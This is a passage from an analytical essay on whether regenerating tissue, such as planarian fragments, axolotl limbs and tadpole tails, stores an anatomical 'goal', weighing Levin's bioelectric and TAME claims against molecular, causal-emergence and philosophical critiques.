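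Two-headed worms also appear without any treatment. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* (2017) criticises a report from Levin's laboratory that space travel had lasting effects on planarians. It cites an older account of four two-headed worms in a single untreated culture, and one of those worms divided into two animals. The Levin Lab argued in a published reply that chance could not explain its results. The spontaneous cases weaken any inference from one or two unusual worms, but they do not undermine the octanol experiments, which had hundreds of fragments and steady proportions.

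### A bottom-up success from the same laboratory

Lobo and colleagues complained in 2012 that, after more than a century of research, no model explained more than one or two key features of planarian regeneration. In response, Lobo and Levin used a computer in 2015 to search for a regulatory network, a set of rules by which genes and their products raise or lower one another's activity. The program proposed networks, simulated published experiments with each one and kept those whose simulated worms best matched the real results, and it found a network that reproduced the experiments. The Levin Lab also lists a 2016 paper in which the same approach identified a regulatory gene, hnf4, and experiments on living worms confirmed its role.

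This result is evidence against Pezzulo and Levin's pessimism about the inverse problem, because a computer worked backwards from shapes to molecular rules, none of which described the finished worm. But the head-to-tail layout of a flatworm is much simpler than a human hand, and the search relied on many past experiments. The result shows that bottom-up modelling can progress further than the 2015 article suggests, but not that it can already design an organ.

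### Molecular switches with a memory

A molecular switch can produce a lasting change after a brief treatment. As Kadiyala, Sprinzak and colleagues (2025), in *From genes to patterns*, explain, a gene whose product promotes its own production can settle at either a low or a high level. Such a system is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states, and which one it occupies can depend on its history. In an invented example, let x be the amount of the product, and suppose that

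dx/dt = 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − x.

The first term is production and the second is breakdown. They balance at x = 0, 0.5 and 2. The amount falls to 0 if it starts below 0.5 and settles at 2 if it starts above 0.5. A treatment that briefly raises x from 0 to 0.6 therefore leaves it at 2 long after the treatment ends. If a high level at the rear wound led to a head, the worm would keep growing two heads, even though the equation contains no description of a worm.

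The model needs only a small addition to produce random outcomes. If the altered tissue started each regeneration with x close to 0.5, small fluctuations would send x to 0 in some fragments and to 2 in others. But this would not explain why the starting value, and therefore the proportion of two-headed worms, stays the same from one cut to the next.

Otsuki and colleagues reported a molecular memory of this kind in the axolotl, a salamander, in *Nature* in 2025. Cells on the little-finger side of the limb keep producing some Hand2, a protein that controls genes, long after the embryo has formed. After an amputation, Hand2 prepares these cells to release a signalling protein called Shh, which raises Hand2 levels. When the limb is complete, Shh production stops but Hand2 remains. The researchers briefly exposed cells from the thumb side to Shh during regeneration, which started the same loop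 and gave those cells a lasting ability to produce Shh.

The axolotl result supports the claim that tissue holds a lasting, rewritable state, and researchers know the molecules involved. But Hand2 records which side of the limb a cell belongs to, not the shape of the whole limb. A body could regrow accurately using many such local records, without any record of its overall shape.

### Tadpoles and antlers

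Tadpoles with scrambled faces grow into largely normal frogs, which is better evidence of error correction than the planarian results. But the experimenters disturbed the anatomy and left the supposed target alone, so the result can't show where a target is stored or whether anyone can rewrite it. Separate work on frog embryos offers voltage patterns in the developing face as a candidate for the stored target. These patterns mark the future positions of the eyes and other organs, and disturbing them shifts the activity of face genes and alters the face.

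Deer antlers show a different kind of memory. A wound to a branched antler in one year can lead to an extra branch at the same place in later years, even though the deer sheds its antlers in between. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) interprets this as a change to a stored target shape, which cells at the growth plate in the scalp hold for months. The antlers may be better evidence of a map than two-headed worms, because the wound can be in many places and the new branch grows where the wound was. But the observation does not show that the record is electrical, since lasting changes in the nerves or cells that supply one part of the antler could also produce a branch there.

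In the tadpole tail experiment, a one-hour change in ion flow restarted regrowth in animals that had lost the ability, and a complete tail formed over eight days. *The Bioelectric Code* (2018) describes a related experiment in which researchers used light to make the cells of a tail stump more negative, and the new tail had a working spinal cord. These results show that an electrical change can trigger the growth of an organ, but not that the electrical state describes the organ. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* (2013) points out that in similar experiments the voltage change carried no information about the muscles, nerves and toenails that grew. The same drug can restart a tail in a tadpole and a leg in a young frog.

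### Tests for a represented goal

*The Role of Bioelectrical Patterns in Regulative Morphogenesis* (2024; in print 2025) simulates several ways voltage could guide growth. Its artificial organisms are squares of 81 cells, and an evolutionary program selected those that came closest to a target pattern. Some had a voltage map that matched the target cell by cell, while others received only a brief, uniform electrical trigger.

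When the researchers erased the voltage, average scores for organisms with a matching map fell from 91 out of 100 to zero. Those that had evolved with a trigger still averaged 58, down from 81, and some were unaffected. Their target was stored mainly in the rules inside their cells, although voltage normally helped start the process. When the researchers rotated the voltage maps, organisms with a matching map built bodies rotated the same way and scored 83, even though they had never encountered the rotated maps.

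The same paper includes a test on planarians. Simulating antidepressants that act on serotonin made the cells worse at interpreting voltage patterns, so their final forms varied more and some organisms became bistable. The researchers then kept trunk fragments of *Dugesia japonica* in two micromolar fluoxetine or sertraline for three days, then in water for a week, and counted heads. They report that the results supported the simulation, but they saw no change in head shape, so the experiment does not confirm the general deterioration of form that the simulation also predicted. Since serotonin has many functions in a worm, a change in head number would not show that the drugs had interfered with a goal.

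Octanol can produce more than two outcomes in another planarian species. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), treated fragments of *Girardia dorotocephala* grew heads shaped like those of other species. A single two-state switch could not produce that range. But the worms remodelled their heads back to the normal shape within several weeks, so the treatment had disrupted how the heads were built without lastingly changing the target shape.

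The rotated maps suggest a more demanding experiment. Researchers could impose a voltage pattern that no planarian normally has, such as one with a head-like region halfway along the body, and then let the fragment regenerate. If it grew into a matching body, a voltage map could explain the result but a switch between one head and two could not. The match might still mean only that each cell had responded to its own voltage by becoming the corresponding cell type. To test whether the tissue was regenerating towards a goal, the researchers would have to remove the imposed voltage, rearrange the new body and cut it in unfamiliar ways. If the tissue returned to the new form each time by a different route, neither a two-state switch nor cells responding separately to their own voltages would be enough to explain it.

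## Whether goals add anything to a molecular explanation

Suppose a planarian returned to an imposed body plan no matter how experimenters cut and rearranged it. A molecular biologist could still object that the word "goal" adds nothing, because every molecule in the worm just followed the laws of chemistry. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what someone means by saying that tissue has a goal.

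When Pezzulo and Levin describe tissue as having a goal, they may mean it only as shorthand. "The stump is trying to grow a leg" is quicker to say than a list of cell divisions, and a complete account of the cells could replace it. They may instead mean that people who think in terms of targets can change a body's anatomy more effectively than people who think in terms of molecules. Or they may mean that the goal is a real cause, a state of the tissue that makes its cells build one shape rather than another. Success at changing anatomy does not establish that the goal is a real cause. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists.

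Pezzulo and Levin make the claim about control when they propose judging models by how well they help people change anatomy, and the claim about causes when they call a stored target "a true kind of memory". They also say they posit "no conscious awareness", which narrows the kind of cause they have in mind but does not make the stored target mere shorthand.

Levin has since extended the argument well beyond regeneration, in a framework he calls Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere, or TAME. It covers anything that pursues an end with some persistence and flexibility, including thermostats and ant colonies but not lumps of granite. Levin and Resnik (2026) defend the framework in *Mind Everywhere*, where they switch more openly between claims about what is useful to an observer and claims about the system itself. They call their position "a pragmatist claim", on which a goal exists whenever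 goal-based tools help people predict and control a system, and they describe the detection of agency as "observer-dependent (not objective)". Yet they also list a planarian's stored pattern as an example of mental representation, beside a baby who puts a teething ring in its mouth, and say that some higher levels of organisation do things that their parts do not.

These statements are hard to combine. Planarians regenerated long before anyone had tools for controlling them, so a goal that exists only relative to an observer's tools cannot have made them regenerate. If Levin and Resnik say instead that the tools detect a goal that was already there, then the tools' success is only evidence for the goal, and a rival explanation of that success could undermine the evidence.

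### Whether a whole can act on its parts

If a target shape makes cells divide, a feature of the whole body seems to affect its parts. Philosophers call this top-down causation, and some think the idea is incoherent. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argue that causes act only within a level, and that a whole is related to its parts by constitution, meaning that the organised parts make up the whole.

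Their main example is the eye. Light changes the shape of rhodopsin, a molecule in the retina, and a chain of reactions then produces an electrical signal. The change in rhodopsin causes the signal, but it does not cause the eye's conversion of light into signals, because it is one stage of that conversion.

Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for distinguishing causation from the relation between a whole and its parts. A cause must be distinct from its effect, so speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half. Causation also usually runs in one direction. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, for example, but the shadow has no effect on the sun. A change in a part, however, is also a change in the whole, and a change in the whole is a change in at least some of its parts. If these changes also caused each other at the same instant, each would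 have to happen before the other. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of these arguments is decisive.

The cosmologist George Ellis, whom Levin and Resnik cite, defends top-down causation. One of his examples is a computer, where the program determines which transistors switch. The same program can run on many different circuits, so Ellis treats the program as the cause, rather than any particular arrangement of electrons. Levin and Resnik apply the point to tissue. They think explaining a bioelectric network's problem-solving by the connections among its cells would be like denying that algorithms exist and using only Maxwell's equations to understand computers.

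That comparison is unfair to most molecular biologists, who can accept that programs are real and ask what in the tissue corresponds to one. A computer's program is stored as charges in its memory, which affect the processor a moment later. The memory and the processor are both parts of the machine, so Craver and Bechtel can describe everything the program does without saying that a whole acts on its own parts. They also accept that an organised system can have effects that none of its parts could have alone, so they could allow that a voltage pattern across a worm's trunk causes a head to grow.

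The dispute therefore matters less for regeneration than the term "top-down" suggests. A thermostat's set point is the position of a dial, a part of the device that acts on another part. A stored anatomical target could work in the same way, as a state of some cells that later affects what they and their neighbours do. Pezzulo and Levin can treat goals as real causes without settling the philosophical question, but they need to find the cell state that stores the target.

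### Causal emergence

Levin and Resnik's claim that higher levels do work of their own relies partly on causal emergence, the theory behind Hoel and Levin's comparison of coarse and fine models. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed it with several colleagues. Its measure of how much an intervention reveals, called effective information, is

EI = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ).

An experimenter can put the system into any of n states. After state i, the possible next states have probabilities pᵢ, and p̄ is the average of these n distributions. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p measures uncertainty in bits and is zero when the outcome is certain. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are overall, and the second measures how much of that variety is noise that would remain even if one knew the starting state.

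A system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to each of those three states with a probability of one third, and from D it never leaves. Averaged over the four starting states, each outcome has a probability of one quarter, so H(p̄) is 2 bits. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, from A, B or C and zero from D, so the average is about 1.19 bits. Effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.

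If we group A, B and C into a single state, G, then G always leads to G and D always leads to D. The average outcome has an entropy of 1 bit and there is no noise, so effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information, which is what Hoel means by causal emergence.

The obvious objection is that the two calculations describe different experiments. Equal weighting starts a quarter of the trials in D when there are four states, but half of them when there are two. If the share is the same in both cases, the advantage disappears:

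| Share of trials that start in D | Information with four states | Information with two states |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| One half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This is not a quirk of the example. When the interventions are the same, grouping states can discard information but never add any.

A defender can reply that an experimenter has to choose some weighting, and that equal weights keep the system's usual behavior from influencing the result, much as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random rather than by their doctors' preferences. Hoel also compared causal emergence to coding in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017). An engineer chooses a code that gets as much information as possible through a noisy line, and a good coarse description does something similar for interventions. In the four-state system, no weighting yields more than 1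 bit, and the two-state description reaches that maximum with an even split.

The reply supports the claim about control, because the grouping lets an experimenter avoid wasting effort on distinguishing A from B. It does not show that G does anything beyond what A, B and C do. The calculation also has nothing to do with goals, since a system of gas molecules might score higher when described by its temperature. To apply the measure to a planarian, researchers would have to measure how reliably different voltage patterns, and different settings of its genes, lead to different bodies, and justify the weighting they used for each.

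### The case against agency

DiFrisco and Gawne make the most sweeping criticism, in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025). They examine the idea that all organisms are capable of goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find "no empirical evidence" that this perspective could advance experimental research. They mainly criticize evolutionary biologists and philosophers who want to add agency to standard evolutionary theory. They cite Levin's later writings as part of this movement but do not discuss his models with Pezzulo.

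DiFrisco and Gawne base part of their case on a problem that Okasha (2023) raises in *Goal attributions in biology*, which is that the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals. Animals reliably progress towards death from many starting points, and gravity keeps most of them near the ground, but nobody would call either outcome a goal. If a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether death was its goal. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that a goal explains nothing unless researchers can link it to some detectable feature of the system other than the outcome, and they doubt that anyone can do so without appealing to natural selection.

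Explanations based on minimum principles risk the same circularity. An explanation would avoid it by citing a state that researchers could measure before regeneration and change to alter the result. The abnormal voltage in Durant and colleagues' cryptic worms may be such a state.

DiFrisco and Gawne explain apparent goals as results of adaptation. For example, some insects lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Past selection produced the egg-laying mechanism, and an unfamiliar surface misdirects it. One could similarly explain a two-headed planarian as the product of a useful mechanism that a drug has disturbed. But one-headed and two-headed worms can have the same ancestors and the same DNA, so selection cannot explain why they regrow differently. The explanation has to include some difference in their present state.

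That difference need not be a goal. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to call such cases multistability, and the simplest example is a bistable gene. They also accept a form of downward causation. A cell's voltage opens and closes its ion channels, and the current through those channels changes the voltage. They regard this as an ordinary mechanism with feedback between scales. They could therefore accept nearly everything in an electrical account of regeneration and object only to calling part of it a goal.

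In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne "tilted at a broad target". He agrees that anyone who says agency escapes physiological and evolutionary explanation should have to meet a high standard of proof. Levin and Resnik do not say that agency escapes physiological explanation. They regard it as guaranteed that some physical mechanism underlies every goal-directed activity.

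### Whose goal it would be

Bourrat and Barron (2026) are more sympathetic in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They reject strong teleology, in which a phenomenon could not, even in principle, be explained without a goal, but accept a weak form that is compatible with a full physical explanation. They do not cite Pezzulo and Levin, but address Levin's wider programme, particularly a 2020 essay he wrote with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They find Levin's writing ambiguous about whether living things really have goals or only behave as if they do.

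Bourrat and Barron test whether something is a candidate for having a goal by imagining it moved to a random place within its normal environment. It qualifies if it can maintain itself and reproduce there. Whole organisms usually pass, as do many cells and some insect colonies. Genes fail because they depend on a cell's machinery to copy them. Tissues generally fail too. For example, a skin graft dies unless it connects to a blood supply. When a part fails, any goal belongs to the larger system, so ascribing it to the part is a mistake.

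By this test, a salamander's stump has no goal of its own, although the salamander might have the goal of restoring its leg. Planarians are a harder case, because a fragment that can grow into a complete animal seems to pass. Bourrat and Barron note that grafting and rearranging tissue works better in these worms. The test is less suited to set points. A thermostat cannot maintain itself or reproduce, yet it has a set point that an engineer can find and change. Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, whereas Pezzulo and Levin's target is a shape.

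They also allow goal explanations for things that fail the test. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood is far shorter than describing its muscle, nerves and fluid dynamics, and thinking of a structure as having a purpose can suggest experiments. But such explanations can omit critical details and mislead researchers. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, which kept them from seeing that the workers collectively control her. In regeneration, "the tissue remembers two heads" could similarly discourage researchers from looking for where in the worm the difference lies.

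Johannes Jaeger, a systems biologist, attacked Levin's framework in a 2024 blog post called "Why TAME is lame". A philosopher sympathetic to Levin responded in Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024). According to this response, Jaeger mainly criticizes Levin for exaggerating the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Jaeger also thinks that Levin's experimental work presupposes a particular metaphysics. The philosopher disagrees, and says that Levin attributes mind to a system only where doing so helps make experimental predictions.

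As his title indicates, Jaeger is criticising the wider programme. Unlike DiFrisco and Gawne, he does not want to remove agency from biology. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, he holds that living things have a kind of agency that AI agents lack, because organisms can judge which problems are relevant to them. For Jaeger, then, Levin's mistake would be to put organisms and machines on a single scale, whereas DiFrisco and Gawne think that talk of agency in simple organisms explains nothing.

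### Levin and Resnik's replies

Levin and Resnik answer general objections and do not name these critics. They say that a claim about a system's goals is a hypothesis about the best way to interact with it, and that only experiments can support it; complex or unpredictable behaviour is not enough. They concede that homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady internal state, may be best explained without mentioning agency. That concession could apply to much of Pezzulo and Levin's case, since a body that restores its anatomy by reducing error might only be keeping its shape steady, as homeostasis does with other internal states.

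One of Pezzulo and Levin's examples suggests a way to test whether goals add anything to a molecular explanation. Planarians placed in a barium solution lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate barium, and changes in the activity of only a handful of genes seem to make this possible. Levin and Resnik see the worms as solving a problem they have never met before. Researchers could expose worms to several other unfamiliar poisons that damage cells in different ways. A general stress response would change the activity of much the same genes each time, whereas a problem-solving system should make changes suited to each poison.

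They also extend Pezzulo and Levin's evolutionary argument. If brains inherited their abilities from older kinds of cell, cognition in other tissues should not be surprising. DiFrisco and Gawne reject this kind of reasoning with the example of birds, whose wingless dinosaur ancestors could not fly "to a lesser degree". The example shows that a complex ability need not evolve from a weaker version of itself. But vision did, since eyes evolved from simpler organs that already detected light. The argument therefore depends on whether anatomical memory is more like flight or more like vision, which we cannot determine from evolutionary continuity alone.

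Levin and Resnik's best-known complaint is that molecular explanations tend to come after a discovery. They argue that knowing the relevant genes and proteins was not enough to discover the capacities they describe, and that researchers found these by applying ideas from behavioural science to cells. This is a good reason to let scientists use such ideas, but an idea can lead to useful hypotheses without being true. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that a daydream of a snake biting its tail had led him to the ring structure of benzene.

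The historical record is also more mixed than the complaint implies. Molecular research led to the discovery of the axolotl's Hand2 memory and of planarians that grow extra heads without β-catenin. In 2010, Levin's laboratory showed that two-headed worms keep their body plan. His first papers with Pezzulo came five years later, so they cannot have prompted the experiment, although an earlier version of the same idea may have.

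### Small triggers and large effects

Levin and Resnik's most practical reply is to compare the information and effort an experimenter puts in with the result that comes out. They call this ratio "a reliable indicator" of whether one has found the best level at which to interact with a system. In one of their examples, a treatment given over the first 24 hours led a vertebrate leg to regrow over a year and a half. In another, a simple signal made cells build an eye. Controlling every cell individually would have taken far more work.

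A high ratio shows that the experimenter did not supply the plan. The instructions for a leg contain much more information than a day's treatment, so most of that information must already have been in the animal. But it could have been there as a fixed sequence of steps that involves no goal, as when one push topples ten thousand dominoes into an elaborate picture.

Genes can also be efficient triggers. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on a single gene, *eyeless*, in parts of fruit fly larvae that do not normally form eyes, and the adult flies had eyes on their legs, wings and antennae. This intervention scores very well on Levin and Resnik's ratio, although it came from conventional genetics and acted on one gene. The ratio can be used to find convenient places to intervene, which may be molecular, but not to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or just undergoing a cascade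 of molecular events.

Interrupting the process would be more informative than measuring the size of the original effect. Researchers could start the regrowth of a frog's leg, then remove or rearrange part of the new tissue after the treatment had ended. A fixed cascade, like a line of falling dominoes, should carry the damage forward into a deformed leg, while a system that corrects errors should still produce a normal one. Correction would not prove that the tissue stores a target, but it would rule out a fixed cascade, which is the simplest alternative.

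### Who uses the models

The efficiency argument would be stronger if other laboratories had obtained results with Pezzulo and Levin's models, but most of the work that builds on these models comes from the two of them and their collaborators. Levin co-authored both main extensions of the eight-cell simulation (Kuchling and colleagues' paper and Pio-Lopez and colleagues' study of tadpoles), as well as Cervera and Mafe's bioelectrical model of barium treatment.

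Levin and Resnik use the earlier papers mainly to support general claims. They cite the 2015 article for the idea that brains and other tissues share algorithms, and the 2016 article for the prospect of repairing bodies from the top down. They acknowledge that "very few approaches" explicitly emphasise the agency of biological components and use terms from behavioural science to influence them, and they cite both articles as examples.

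Outside this circle, most of the response has come from philosophers and theorists, who tend to discuss Levin's broader claims about agency. Developmental biologists can often explain the same phenomena without the models. For example, Otsuki and colleagues' explanation of the axolotl's Hand2 memory needs neither a target shape nor free energy.

Levin and Resnik find that mainstream work on development increasingly uses words such as "memory", "error" and "decision-making". This is weak evidence that the top-down models influenced that work, because the vocabulary is older than the models. One of the studies they cite as an example, on how fruit fly embryos achieve precise proportions, dates from 2002.
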